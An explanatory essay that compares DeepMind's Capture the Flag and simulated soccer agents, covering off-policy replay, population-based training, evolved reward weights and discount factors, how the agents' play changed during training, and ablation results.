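The Capture the Flag agents learned from segments of play soon after they happened. The soccer agents instead stored their play in a replay buffer and learned from it repeatedly, so one match could contribute to many updates. This is off-policy learning, because the stored play comes from an older version of the policy being trained.

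For each update of the critic, the program drew a random snippet of 40 steps, or two seconds of play, and compared the critic's estimate at the start with a target built from the snippet's rewards and later estimates. A correction called Retrace reduced the influence of stored actions that the current policy was less likely to choose than the old one. If the current policy was half as likely to choose an action, the terms from that step onwards counted half as much, and if it would never choose the action, they dropped out. The later estimates came from a separate copy of the critic, updated only every 100 training steps to keep the target stable.

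The actor, or policy network, learned through an algorithm called SVG0 (stochastic value gradients). For each number in an action, the network produced a bell curve, and the program drew the value from that curve. Because these numbers vary continuously, the program could calculate how a slight change in the action would change the critic's estimate. It then adjusted the policy to shift its actions toward higher estimates. An extra term rewarded varied actions, and evolution also tuned the size of that term.

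Retrace corrects for changes in the agent's own policy but not for changes in the other players. A snippet from much earlier in training may show opponents playing in ways they no longer do, and the critic would learn to predict results that no longer occur. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that replay is not always sound when several agents learn at once, and they limited the buffer to relatively recent play.

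The critic also had to account for who was playing. The same position is worth more against a weak team than against a strong one, but the observations didn't identify the players. The program chose the four players for each match uniformly at random from the population of 32. If all four were different, an agent could meet 13,485 combinations of teammate and opponents. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the critic a memory, using a recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory), so that it could estimate how good the players were from their earlier behaviour. The program stored the critic's memory with each snippet. On replay, the critic started from that memory and updated it as the snippet went on.

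Agents use the critic only during training, so a policy without memory can still benefit from a critic that has it. Liu and colleagues trained agents of both kinds.

Replay also makes it harder to compare how much training agents needed. The soccer experiments measured training in billions of frames that each agent's learner took from the buffer, and a frame could count more than once. Samtani and colleagues put the original training at 40 to 80 billion interactions and reported good play after just under 40 million, about 1,000 times fewer. Liu and colleagues, however, noted that the number of actual game steps was much lower than the number of frames processed. The real reduction was therefore probably much smaller. It also came from a different approach, with hand-set rewards and three stages of training, alone, then one against one, then two against two.

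### Ratings and evolution

The program updated each agent's Elo rating after every match:

new rating = old rating + 0.1 × (result − expected result)

In the rating update, a win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the expected result was the predicted chance of winning. A team's rating was the average of its members' ratings, whereas in Capture the Flag it was the sum. A win against an equally rated team added 0.05 points. Liu and colleagues kept the changes small because individual soccer results depended heavily on luck.

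An agent first became eligible to copy another after its learner had processed 2 billion frames, and again after every further 400 million. Over 50 billion frames, the length of training for the agents in the final tournament, this gives about 120 opportunities. At each one, the program picked another agent at random from those that had processed at least 400 million frames since their own last change. The eligible agent copied it if its expected win rate against it was below 0.47. The corresponding rating gap is

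400 × log₁₀(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 21 points

This rule is clearer than the one in Capture the Flag because only the weaker agent can copy. It probably also allowed copying at a much smaller rating gap. The low threshold is reasonable because ratings change in small steps, so luck alone should rarely produce a 21-point gap between settled ratings.

When an agent copied another, it took the whole network, but for each hyperparameter, including the reward weights and discount factors, it had an equal chance of keeping its own value or taking the other agent's. This is called crossover in evolutionary computing. With four weights and four discount factors, only about one copy in 128 would get all eight values from the same agent, whereas in Capture the Flag every copy took the whole set.

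Crossover can combine a good setting from each agent, and it keeps more variety in the population, but it can separate settings that work well together. Suppose one agent has a weight of 0.05 on speed to the ball and a discount factor of 0.95, and another has 0.01 and 0.99. An unbroken chase at a speed of 1 is worth 1 to both, since 0.05 × 20 and 0.01 × 100 both equal 1. The same chase would be worth 5 to a copy with the weight of 0.05 and the discount factor of 0.99, and 0.2 to a copy with the opposite mix. The network would then have to adapt to an incentive that neither agent had learned from.

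Each hyperparameter then had a 10% chance of changing by 20%. Liu and colleagues don't say whether the program applied this change to the discount factor itself or to its difference from 1. If it changed the discount factor itself, a decrease would take 0.99 to 0.792 and cut the horizon from five seconds (100 steps) to about a quarter of a second. An increase would take it above 1, so the program would have to cap it, and Liu and colleagues did limit discount factors to a valid range. Changing the difference from 1 would have a much smaller effect, moving the horizon from 100 steps to either 83 or 125.

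After copying another agent, an agent stopped learning until its buffer had filled with fresh play, because the old contents came from the network it had just discarded. But the written procedure has no step that updates the agent's rating. If the agent kept its old rating, that rating would be at least 21 points too low for its new, strong network. Since the team's rating is an average, a 21-point error shifts the expected result by only about 1.5 percentage points. The agent's rating would therefore rise by about 0.0015 points a match at first and take around 14,000 matches to make up most of the difference. Until then, the program might replace the agent again because of its low rating.

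### The two systems compared

The table gives the settings of the full FTW agent and of the soccer agents with separate discount factors.

| Setting | Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues | Soccer, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Five minutes | Up to 45 seconds, ends at first goal |
| Input | 84 by 84 pixels | 93 numbers |
| Actions | 15 a second, from 540 combinations | 20 a second, three continuous numbers |
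| Population | 30 agents | 32 agents |
| Choice of players | Similar skill more likely | Uniformly at random |
| Reward signals | 13 game events | Two events and two speeds |
| Discount factor | 0.99 for everything | One per signal, evolved |
| Value estimates | One | One per signal |
| Learning data | Recent play, with V-trace correction | Replay buffer, with Retrace correction |
| Team rating | Sum of members' ratings | Average of members' ratings |
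| Copying rule | 70% win probability, wording unclear | Expected win rate below 47% |
| What a copy receives | Network and all settings | Network, and each setting with probability one half |
| Mutation | 5% chance of a 20% change | 10% chance of a 20% change |
| Wait between changes | 1,000 matches | 400 million replayed frames, after an initial 2 billion |
| Training per agent | 2 billion game steps | 50 billion replayed frames in the final tournament |

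## What did the evolved weights come to emphasise?

In Capture the Flag, the weights shifted from picking up the flag towards tagging opponents and preventing captures. In soccer, they shifted away from running at the ball and towards goals, at first mainly scoring them. Both groups of researchers plotted these shifts as curves and gave almost no numbers in the text. The curves need careful reading because a weight can grow by chance, or without having more effect on what an agent does.

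### Three of the thirteen weights in Capture the Flag

Jaderberg and colleagues plotted the weights of three events over the 450,000 matches of training. The table compares them with the default Quake points.

| Event | Default Quake points | Evolved weight during training |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks up the flag | 1 | Large early, smaller later |
| The agent tags an opponent | 1, or 2 if the opponent carries the flag | Reward roughly doubled |
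| The opponents capture the flag | 0 | Penalty roughly doubled |

A large weight on flag pickups makes sense early in training. A capture requires picking up the flag and carrying it home, so rewarding the pickup lets an agent that has only just learned to reach the flag earn a reward long before its first capture. Once the agent captures regularly, its estimate of the return already rises at the pickup, because a capture will probably follow, so a separate pickup reward adds little.

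The clearest difference from Quake's points is the penalty for an opposing capture, but the researchers introduced that penalty themselves when they set the signs of the weights. Mutation only multiplied weights, so a search that started from Quake's points could not have changed the seven zeros among them, including the one for an opposing capture.

The published description also does not specify which tagging reward grew, since the thirteen events include one for tagging a flag carrier and another for tagging anyone else. If all the weights are equal in size, an agent gains reward by letting an opponent take its team's flag and then winning it back. Suppose the attempt fails with probability p and the opponents then capture. Ignoring discounting, this strategy increases expected reward if p is below one third. If the capture penalty and the reward for tagging a carrier both double, the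 threshold rises to 0.4, so guarding the flag becomes less attractive. If the capture penalty doubles along with the other tagging reward, the threshold falls to 0.25, so guarding becomes more attractive.

The curves show the "relative magnitude" of the weights, but Jaderberg and colleagues did not define what they are relative to. If each curve shows a weight's share of the total, that share could double because the other weights shrank, even if the weight itself stayed the same. It is also unclear whether each curve follows a single agent or averages all 30. The researchers plotted the average and spread across the population for three hyperparameters, including the learning rate, but described the reward curves only as the weights of "the agent".

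The preprint and its supplement don't show how the other ten weights evolved. Jaderberg and colleagues' 2019 public account also shows only some of the internal rewards. If the rest have been published, they are most likely in the supplement to the *Science* version. The ten include the weight on the agent's own captures, which are worth six times as much as a pickup in Quake. Without that weight, we can't tell from the three plotted curves whether evolution raised or lowered this ratio.

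### Four weights and four discount factors in soccer

Liu and colleagues found that the weight on running at the ball quickly lost relative importance. The penalty for conceding a goal shrank towards zero early in training, becoming smaller than the reward for scoring, then grew again towards the end. They interpreted this as agents learning first to score and later to defend as well. They described no trend for the fourth weight, on the ball's speed towards the goal.

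Even with a conceding penalty near zero, players were worse off when their team conceded, because the match ended at the first goal and they lost any chance of scoring or earning more speed bonuses. Capture the Flag matches continued after a capture, so an explicit penalty matters more there. The penalty may also have been of little use to beginners in soccer because they can cause a goal just by kicking the ball in the right direction, whereas preventing one requires reacting to opponents.

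In a simpler agent with one discount factor for all signals, the factor rose during training. When each signal had its own, the factors for scoring, conceding and the ball's speed towards the goal rose, so agents looked further ahead for all three. The factor for running at the ball fell quickly once the agents had learned basic movements. Liu and colleagues had expected different signals to need different discount factors and took these changes as confirmation.

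It makes sense that the weights on the two speed signals diverged, because the ball's speed can count against a player as well as for it. If the ball rolls towards the opponents' goal at 5 metres per second for one second, then rolls back at the same speed, the player's discounted total is about +41 with a discount factor of 0.95, because the later loss counts for less. With a factor of 0.999, the total is about +2. A longer horizon therefore removes most of the reward for moving the ball back and forth. The bonus for running at the ball is never negative, so a longer horizon only increases its total.

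The weight curves and the curves for the separate discount factors may come from different agents. Liu and colleagues discussed the weights when they introduced shaping rewards, and only later gave each signal its own discount factor. If the weight curves come from the earlier agent, its weight on running at the ball fell while the single discount factor shared by all the signals probably rose.

### Weight and influence

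How much a reward affects an agent depends not only on its weight but also on how often the rewarded event happens, how soon it comes and how large the other rewards are. The numbers in this table are invented for a Capture the Flag agent whose weights change in the directions that Jaderberg and colleagues reported.

| Event | Early weight | Early events per match | Early total | Late weight | Late events per match | Late total |
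|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the flag | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Tags an opponent | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Opponents capture | −2 | 3 | −6 | −4 | 1 | −4 |

Although the weight on pickups halves, the agent earns twice as much reward from them because it has become better at reaching the flag. The penalty for opposing captures doubles, but the agent loses less reward from it because opponents score less often. Judged by total reward, pickups become more important and opposing captures less important, the opposite of what the weights alone suggest.

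The totals can mislead too, because learning depends on how much the total changes when the agent acts differently. If the late agent stopped guarding its flag and opponents captured it five times instead of once, the agent would lose another 16, compared with 8 at the early weight. A penalty can therefore strongly affect play even if the agent rarely incurs it. An event that happens equally often whatever the agent does adds to its total without affecting what the agent learns.

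Doing this calculation for the real agents would require event counts from throughout training. In the 2019 public account, Jaderberg and colleagues charted average captures, pickups, returned flags and tags per player, but these averages were for people and for trained agents with an added reaction delay.

The effect of a reward weight also depends on when the event happens. With Capture the Flag's fixed discount factor of 0.99, a reward loses half its value every 69 steps, or 4.6 seconds. Doubling the penalty for an opposing capture has the same effect on the return as moving the capture 4.6 seconds closer. A penalty of 4 for a capture 20 seconds away subtracts about 0.2 from the current return, while a reward of 0.5 for a tag two seconds away adds about 0.37. An agent with these weights would leave its flag to chase the tag even if doing so made the capture certain.

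In soccer the discount factor also changed, which can strengthen or weaken a shift in the weights. If a single discount factor rises from 0.99 to 0.995 while the weights stay the same, an unbroken chase after the ball doubles in value. A goal 20 seconds away becomes about 7.5 times as valuable, but a goal one second away gains only about a tenth. The change therefore raises the value of chasing relative to a close goal but lowers it relative to a distant one.

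The overall scale of the rewards also matters, because doubling all four reward weights in soccer changes the balance between the return and the bonus for varied actions in the same way as halving the entropy cost, which scales that bonus. Liu and colleagues reported that the entropy cost fell slowly during training, which they described as a shift from exploring to using what the agents had learned. A rise in all the reward weights together would have pushed the policy the same way, but it would not show up in curves of relative importance.

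The bars in the soccer videos give some direct evidence of each signal's influence. The two speed signals still dominated the bars early in a match, although the weight on running at the ball had fallen long before. This can happen because a player can earn a speed bonus at every step, while a match has at most one goal. But the bars show expected return, not how much each signal affected the choice of action, which the method of MacGlashan and colleagues measures.

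### Selection or chance

Even where a weight's effect is clear, its rise may not mean that a higher weight helped agents win. In Capture the Flag, an agent copied another's network and settings together. If one agent happened to have a very good learning rate and a tagging reward of 3, where most agents had 1.5, the population's average tagging reward could double as others copied it, because of the learning rate alone. Biologists similarly say a neutral gene is hitchhiking when it spreads because it sits next to a useful one.

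Crossover reduced this problem in soccer. A useless weight could still spread with a strong network, but more slowly.

Random mutation could also move weights a long way, more often down than up. Over 450 rounds, the most a Capture the Flag agent could go through, a weight with no effect on winning would have about a one in nine chance of at least doubling. On average, one or two of thirteen such weights would therefore double by chance. Jaderberg and colleagues reported two that doubled, and they chose which three weights to plot. Selection may well have raised both, but chance could also have done so.

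Averaging over 30 agents removes less luck than it seems to, because the agents are related. Suppose that in each round half of them copy another agent at random. By a standard calculation from population genetics, all 30 then share a single ancestor from about 56 rounds earlier, on average. Any change to a weight before that point happened in one line of descent. If strong agents are copied more often, the common ancestor is more recent still. The agents would end up with similar weights even if those weights weren't good, so a narrow spread across the population doesn't show that selection favoured a value. Bunched lines in Liu and colleagues' plots, which show every agent as a grey line, are weak evidence for the same reason. Jaderberg and colleagues listed the difficulty of keeping a population diverse among the method's limitations.

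How a weight changed during training can be more informative than its final value. In soccer, three downward mutations would roughly halve a weight. Each copy had about a 5% chance of a downward mutation, so a single line of descent would need about 60 copies on average, or 24 billion frames. The weight on running at the ball fell quickly, which suggests that mutation alone did not cause the fall. Each agent began with randomly drawn settings, so the simplest explanation is that agents that started with a low weight did better and others copied them. Hitchhiking could produce the same fall if the strongest early network happened to have a low weight. The conceding penalty is harder to explain by chance, because it fell and then rose again, whereas random changes push weights down on average.

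Repeating the whole experiment is a better test. A weight that only hitchhikes or drifts should take a different path each time, while one that matters should tend to move the same way. Liu and colleagues trained one of their soccer agents, which had no memory in either its policy or its critic, three times from different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices). The critic's learning rate and the entropy cost followed consistent paths in all three runs. The policy's learning rate was less consistent, so they concluded that performance was more sensitive to the critic's learning rate.

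They named no reward weight among the consistent settings in this test and did not otherwise comment on the reward weights. The description doesn't make clear whether the repeated agent used the two speed signals, since they also trained a version without memory that learned only from scoring and conceding. No published repeated runs therefore confirm that the weight on running at the ball falls or that the conceding penalty recovers.

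Three runs would be a weak test in any case. If a setting is equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all three runs will agree on the direction one time in four, so about three of a dozen settings with no effect would look consistent. Similar paths throughout training are harder to get by chance, though, than the same direction at the end. A check that needs less compute would be to give every agent an extra reward weight for an event that never happens. Because that weight could not affect learning, its path would show how far copying and mutation alone move a weight. Only weights that moved much further would count as evidence of selection.

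## How did play change while the weights changed?

As the weights evolved, the Capture the Flag agents began following their teammates, then stopped and spent more time defending their own base. The soccer players stopped crowding round the ball and learned to pass over long distances. Jaderberg and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both noted that changes in play matched changes in the weights, but neither group described an experiment that tested whether the weights caused the changes in play.

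### Sorting Capture the Flag play into 32 behaviours

To count behaviours such as defending the base without defining them first, Jaderberg and colleagues had an algorithm group similar moments of play and then looked at what each group contained. For each agent they analysed, they recorded 1,000 matches in which two copies of the agent played a pair of Quake's scripted bots, set to level 3 of 5. They cut the recordings into two-second clips of 30 steps each.

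At each step the program recorded 56 yes-or-no features from the game engine, not from the agent's pixels. They included whether the agent was in its home base, whether it could see its teammate, and whether an opponent held the flag of the agent's team. A 30-step clip was therefore a table of 1,680 zeros and ones, and two clips of similar behaviour could differ in many entries.

A variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks, reduced each table to 128 numbers. The first network compressed the clip and the second tried to rebuild it, so the first learned to keep the information most useful for rebuilding. The researchers then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to 400,000 compressed clips. This model treats the compressed clips as points from a fixed number of bell-shaped clouds, here 32, and estimates where each cloud lies. The researchers treated each cloud as one behaviour,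 so a five-minute match became a sequence of 150 behaviours. The frequency of each behaviour over many matches summarised how an agent played.

The algorithm formed the groups, and people gave them names such as "home base defence". The features also limited what the algorithm could find. Two agents that stood in the same room for different reasons could end up in the same group, and a two-second clip can't show a plan that takes twenty seconds.

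### Camping, following and defending

Jaderberg and colleagues plotted three of the 32 behaviours over the 450,000 training matches. One, waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear, developed early. This lets a player pick up the flag again as soon as it returns.

The second, following a teammate, became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. A follower can pick up the flag if an opponent tags the carrier, but while both players are together, nobody guards the base. In their 2019 public account, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that following became less common as agents learned to cooperate in a more complementary way.

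The third, defending the home base, was most common late in training. The researchers described it as resurging, which implies that agents had defended earlier and then done so less.

The agents played the same bots in every recording, so the changes in play came from the agents themselves. By the end of training, they beat these bots almost every time. Since the bots posed little threat, the defending seen late in training was probably a habit the agents had learned from playing each other.

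The researchers also compared the agents' fingerprints with those of human players by measuring how much the two sets of frequencies overlapped. The agents played most like humans after 200,000 matches, less than halfway through training. The rise in home defence at the end of training therefore came while the agents were moving away from human play.

### From chasing the ball to spreading out

For soccer, Liu and colleagues defined their statistics in advance. One of them, a player's average speed towards the ball, rose quickly at the start of training and later fell. Another, the share of time that teammates were at least 5 metres apart, fell at first, as both players rushed to the ball, and then rose.

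A pass meant that two players on the same team kicked the ball in succession, and an interception meant that the second kick came from the other team. The total number of each stayed flat throughout training. The pitch was 24 metres long, and passes of more than 10 metres increased dramatically, while interceptions over that distance stayed flat. By the end of training, long passes and long interceptions were equally common.

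If the total stayed flat while long passes increased, short passes must have become rarer. Many of the early short passes were probably accidents, because two teammates who both chase the ball will often touch it one after the other. Long passes are therefore a better measure of teamwork than the total. As a rough baseline, if each of the three other players were equally likely to make the next kick, interceptions would be twice as common as passes. By the end, the ratio of passes to interceptions at long range was higher than that.

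A later DeepMind experiment found much the same order of events with far more complicated bodies. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained humanoid players with 56 controllable joint movements, in three separate populations of 16. They measured division of labour as the share of time that exactly one player on a team was within 2 metres of the ball. This share fell over roughly the first 24 hours of training, as players learned to run and to win the ball, and then rose above 0.85. By the end, 6% of ball touches were passes of at least 5 metres, and about 40% of passes travelled more than 10 metres. The order therefore does not depend on one population or one kind of body. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the evolved weights, though, because the humanoids' reward weights evolved too.

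### A staged chance to pass

Match statistics can't show whether a player passed because its teammate was in a good position. So in 2019 Liu and colleagues set up a situation where passing was clearly a good idea. One player had the ball, both opponents stood in front of it in the middle of the pitch, and its teammate was off to the left or the right. They tested two saved versions of one agent, from 5 billion and 80 billion steps of training. For each version, they ran 100 episodes with the teammate on each side and counted passes and interceptions in the first 100 steps, or five seconds.

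| Training steps | Teammate's side | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Left | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion | Right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion | Left | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion | Right | 56 | 27 |

The counts are numbers of events, not percentages of episodes. With the teammate on the right at 5 billion steps, they add up to 121, so some episodes must have contained more than one event. With the left and right cases combined, passes rose from 14% of events early in training (31 of 221) to 72% late in training (132 of 183).

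Liu and colleagues wrote that the early agent always tried to dribble, wherever its teammate was. Such an agent could still produce the 31 passes. If it tended to push the ball to the right, a teammate on that side would sometimes reach it first, but a teammate on the left never would. The later agent completed many passes on both sides, so its choice of direction must have depended on where its teammate stood.

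The test covered a single agent, so it is weak evidence of how common this skill was across the population. The result was more modest in the humanoid version of the test, where Liu and colleagues scored how often the player with the ball kicked it forwards and towards its teammate's side. The score dropped below 50% early in training and reached only 60% later.

### Swapping in false positions

The soccer researchers also measured how much a player's choices depended on each part of its observation. At each step, they replaced one part, such as the ball's position, with 10 valid alternatives and compared the policy's action probabilities before and after the swap. If changing the ball's position barely changes those probabilities, the policy depends little on where the ball is.

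The comparison used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Each number in a soccer action came from a bell curve. If a swap moves the centre of the curve by a distance d and leaves its width σ unchanged, then

KL divergence = d² / (2σ²)

A shift of one width gives 0.5 and a shift of two widths gives 2.

Liu and colleagues found that the ball's position mattered most, and that its influence peaked early. The other players' positions had little influence until about 5 billion steps, when their influence began to grow and teammates began to spread out and run less directly at the ball. Between 5 and 20 billion steps, the teammate's position mattered more than either opponent's, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that players learned to use a teammate before they learned to deal with opponents. They added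 that the gap between teammate and opponents eventually widened because opponents became more relevant. This explanation is hard to follow, since more attention to opponents should narrow a gap in the teammate's favour.

Part of the growth over time could come from the measure itself. Liu and colleagues reported that the bonus for varied actions shrank during training, which would tend to make the bell curves narrower. If σ halves, the same shift in the centre gives four times the divergence. Comparing two objects at the same stage of training avoids most of this problem, and Liu and colleagues reported such ratios for the humanoids. After about five hours of training, a false ball position changed the policy 40 times as much as a false teammate position. By the end of training, the ratio was less than 5.

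The original test also worked only for agents without memory, because an agent's memory would still hold the real earlier positions. The humanoid researchers avoided this problem by swapping positions only at the first step of a match. Both versions measure sensitivity to a teammate's position, not cooperation, since a player that only tries to avoid colliding with its teammate would also respond to that position.

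### Passing without a reward for passing

None of the four soccer signals rewarded a pass, but a pass could still raise a player's return because the player gained as much from a teammate's goal as from its own. If the critic learned that a goal was more likely when a well-placed teammate had the ball, passing to that teammate raised the estimated return, and the actor learned to do it more often.

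Whether this happens depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a player can dribble at two opponents, with a 20% chance of a goal after three seconds, or pass, with a 35% chance of a goal after six seconds. If a goal gives a reward of 1 and nothing else counts, dribbling is worth 0.109 and passing 0.105 with a discount factor of 0.99. With 0.999, dribbling is worth 0.188 and passing 0.310. Evolution raised the discount factor for scoring during training, towards values at which a slower, shared attack is worth more.

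The signal for the ball's speed towards the goal probably helped as well. It rewarded a long kick upfield no matter who received it, so some of the 10-metre passes may have begun as long kicks that a teammate happened to reach. But a player had a reason to aim at its teammate, because an opponent who intercepted the ball would soon send it back and some of the reward would be lost.

The humanoid players provide some evidence that the critic learned the value of a pass. In the staged test, Liu and colleagues compared the estimated return from scoring when the ball travelled towards the teammate with the estimate when it travelled away. For roughly the first ten hours of training, the estimate was lower when the ball travelled towards the teammate. Later it was higher, for both the passer and the receiver. The researchers attributed the teamwork to the competitive pressure to play well.

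### Did the weights cause the changes in play?

In Capture the Flag, the penalty for an opposing capture doubled, and home defence became more common late in training. Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that the rise in defending was "in line with" the larger penalty. The shared timing is weak evidence that the penalty caused the rise, because many things change in one direction over a long training run. With 32 behaviours and 13 weights, there were also 416 possible pairs, so some would move together by chance.

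The larger penalty need not have favoured defence, either, since its effect depended on which of the two tagging rewards grew along with it.

There are several other ways to explain the late defending:

- **Stronger opponents.** All 30 agents were improving, so an unguarded flag became more costly even if the penalty stayed the same.
- **More training.** Defending may simply take longer to learn. Jaderberg and colleagues found that the agent's network represented useful facts about the flags before facts about tagging or its teammate. Late in training, the agent's memory also recalled the entrances to both bases, which would help a defender.
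- **Other settings.** Eight hyperparameters evolved at the same time as the rewards. Agents without the two-speed memory never waited in the opponents' base, although their rewards evolved too, so at least one behaviour depended on more than rewards.
- **Copying.** Behaviour can hitchhike just as a weight can. Defending could have spread because a successful network already did it, whatever its reward table contained.

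Changes in play could also affect the weights. Once agents defend well, a large penalty may be safer because they seldom incur it.

The link between weights and play is tighter in soccer, where one weight directly rewarded speed towards the ball. Liu and colleagues wrote that the players' behaviour mirrored the fall in this weight, and a player with a smaller bonus for running at the ball does have less reason to chase it. But better opponents could also have discouraged chasing, because they would take more advantage of the space left when both players go after the ball. The discount factors changed during the same period too. Liu and colleagues trained some agents without the two speed signals, which could have shown whether players spread out anyway, but they reported no comparison of spacing or passing.

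Jaderberg and colleagues trained two populations with the same network, one on Quake's fixed points, which carry no penalty for an opposing capture, and one on evolved rewards. Comparing how they played would have been useful, but the behaviour analysis left out the fixed-points population. It did include an agent trained on the fixed points by self-play, but that agent differed from the others in its opponents as well as its rewards.

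A better test would start from agents saved midway through training, before home defence increased, and continue their training in four ways. Two runs would keep the midway reward weights fixed and two would use the late ones. In each pair, one run would face opponents saved midway through training and the other would face late opponents. Copying would be switched off, and all other settings would follow the same schedule in the four runs. The table gives the change in home defence that each explanation predicts.

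| Continued training | Weights are the cause | Opponents are the cause | More training is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway weights, midway opponents | No rise | No rise | Rise |
| Late weights, midway opponents | Rise | No rise | Rise |
| Midway weights, late opponents | No rise | Rise | Rise |
| Late weights, late opponents | Rise | Rise | Rise |

If only the last run showed a rise, both the weights and the opponents would be necessary for it. All thirteen weights could differ between the two tables, so a fifth run with the late weights for everything except the capture penalty would show whether the penalty was responsible.

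Researchers have replayed the results of population-based training (PBT) in this way before, though not to study behaviour. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* reports that a learning-rate schedule PBT had found for an image-recognition task reached 71.7% accuracy when rerun, against 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. A schedule can therefore be evaluated separately from the population that produced it.

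Starting from an agent midway through training is important because late settings may not suit a beginner. *Population Based Training for Data Augmentation and Regularization in Speech Recognition* (2020) reports that a model trained from the start with the final values PBT had found did much worse than both the PBT run and the baseline. A Capture the Flag agent that began with the late weights might never learn to reach the flag reliably, and then its failure to defend would not show the penalty's effect.

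A smaller version would halve the capture penalty in a late agent and train it for another 4,000 matches, four times the original burn-in period. This would take less than 1% of the original training per agent. The policy network received its own last reward as an input, so halving the penalty would change that input as well as the incentive. To change only the incentive, the researchers would have to keep feeding the network the reward at its old size.

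## How much did evolved rewards add to winning?

Evolved rewards probably helped the Capture the Flag agents a good deal. In a test without opponents, agents that learned from them fetched an average of 23 flags a match, while similar agents that learned from Quake's default points fetched 14. But this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of evolving the weights from the benefit of rewarding more kinds of event, and the soccer experiments have no equivalent comparison. Both groups of researchers relied on ablations, in which they trained versions of a system with parts removed to find out what each part contributed.

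### Five versions of the Capture the Flag agent

Jaderberg and colleagues trained five versions of their agent, once on indoor maps and once on outdoor maps. The table lists them from the simplest to the most complete.

| Version | Teammates and opponents | Internal reward | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play on results | Copies of itself | Match result only | One LSTM |
| Self-play on default points | Copies of itself | Quake's default points | One LSTM |
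| Population on default points | Population with PBT | Quake's default points | One LSTM |
| Population on evolved rewards | Population with PBT | Evolved weights on 13 events | One LSTM |
| Full FTW agent | Population with PBT | Evolved weights on 13 events | Two-speed network |

Comparing the two populations with a single LSTM isolates the effect of evolved rewards, because both have the same network, matchmaking and copying. The other steps combine more changes. Replacing self-play with a population gives an agent more varied opponents, lets evolution tune the learning rate and other settings, and uses the computation of a whole population instead of one agent.

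The last step replaces the single LSTM with the two-speed memory network, which has a fast LSTM that updates at every step and a slow one that updates every 5 to 20 steps, or roughly every 0.3 to 1.3 seconds. The slow LSTM predicts a probability distribution over a set of internal numbers for the steps until its next update. The fast LSTM uses the latest image to form its own distribution over the same numbers, and the agent samples from this second distribution to choose its action. Training penalizes the KL divergence between the two distributions, so the agent learns to depart from the slow prediction only when new information makes that worthwhile. This encourages the agent to remember what it has seen and to act consistently over several steps. The researchers also gave the two LSTMs a shared external memory for storing and retrieving information. The other versions apparently lacked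 this memory, so the last step probably reflects the combined effect of both additions.

Stooke, Dalibard and colleagues (2020) also used the two-speed idea in *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They combined one slow LSTM with three fast ones and reported better learning on tasks that require long-term memory.

### Elo ratings during training

The published training curves show three of the five versions, on a scale where an agent that acts at random is rated about 500. In the 2019 public account by Jaderberg and colleagues, the agent that learned only from match results stayed near that level throughout training. The self-play agent trained on default points did much better but peaked below strong human players, whom Synced (2019), a technology news site, put at 1300. The full FTW agent reached nearly 1600.

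The FTW agent's final rating was about 300 points or more above that of the self-play agent trained on default game points. Since a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, a 300-point lead per player gives a team of two FTW agents about a 97% chance of beating two self-play agents. But the two agents differ in their opponents, rewards and memory, so we can't tell from their ratings how much of the lead came from evolved rewards.

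A comparison of what the agents' networks had learned has the same limitation. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read facts about the match from each agent's internal state. The classifier for whether both flags were lying dropped away from their bases scored 91% for the FTW agent and 70% for the agent trained by self-play on default points, where guessing would score 50%. The difference could come from any of the three changes.

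Jaderberg and colleagues ran tournaments on maps of several sizes, with one to four players per side. They concluded that the components worked best together.

### Fetching flags without opponents

The flag-fetching test measures evolved rewards more directly. The researchers removed the opposing team and counted how many flags two copies of the same agent captured per match, over 10,000 matches on unfamiliar indoor maps. None of the Capture the Flag agents had trained for this task. For comparison, the researchers also tested Quake's scripted bots and two agents trained only on fetching, with a reward of 1 for picking up or capturing a flag.

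| Player | Average flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play on default points | 9 |
| Scripted bots | 14 |
| Population on default points | 14 |
| Population on evolved rewards | 23 |
| Full FTW agent | 37 |
| Fetch-trained agent with one LSTM | 30 |
| Fetch-trained agent with the two-speed network | 44 |

Evolved rewards raised the average from 14 to 23 flags, a factor of about 1.6. Training in a population and the two-speed network each raised it by a similar factor. By this measure, evolved rewards account for about a third of the improvement from 9 to 37 flags, whether we compare the flags added at each step or the factors.

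The two-speed network added 14 flags both for agents trained on fetching and for agents trained on Capture the Flag with evolved rewards, so its benefit did not depend on evolved rewards, at least in this test. Evolved rewards added nine flags to the weaker network, but they might have added more or less to the two-speed network. We can't tell, because none of the five versions combined the two-speed network with default points.

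The fetching score also doesn't measure how often an agent wins. The task has no one to tag and no flag to defend, yet the evolved weights shifted during training towards tagging and preventing captures. Those shifts could hardly have helped with fetching, so the extra flags must have come from something else, such as a large early reward for picking up the flag or the rewards for a teammate's pickups. Evolved rewards might have helped more in real matches than in this task, because defending also counts there, or less, because an agent that fetches flags quickly can still lose to one that tags well.

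Playing 10,000 matches gives precise averages for the agents tested, but training the same version again could produce a better or worse agent. Jaderberg and colleagues reported no repeated training runs for these versions, so the size of that variation is unknown. A jump from 14 to 23 is probably too large to be luck alone, but the exact factor of 1.6 is unreliable.

### More events, better weights or changing weights?

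Of the seven events that default points ignore, five are bad for the agent's team, such as an opposing capture, and two are good things a teammate does. Switching to evolved rewards gave the agent these extra events to learn from, changed how much each event counted, and let those amounts vary during training. Any of these three changes could explain the extra flags.

Suppose an agent can either attempt a capture with a one in ten chance of success or stand guard and be certain of preventing an opposing capture. Ignoring discounting, the attempt earns 0.6 default points on average, while guarding earns none unless the agent also tags someone or returns the flag. But preventing a capture helps win the match as much as making one, so guarding is ten times as valuable as the attempt. A fixed penalty for opposing captures could correct this mismatch without evolution.

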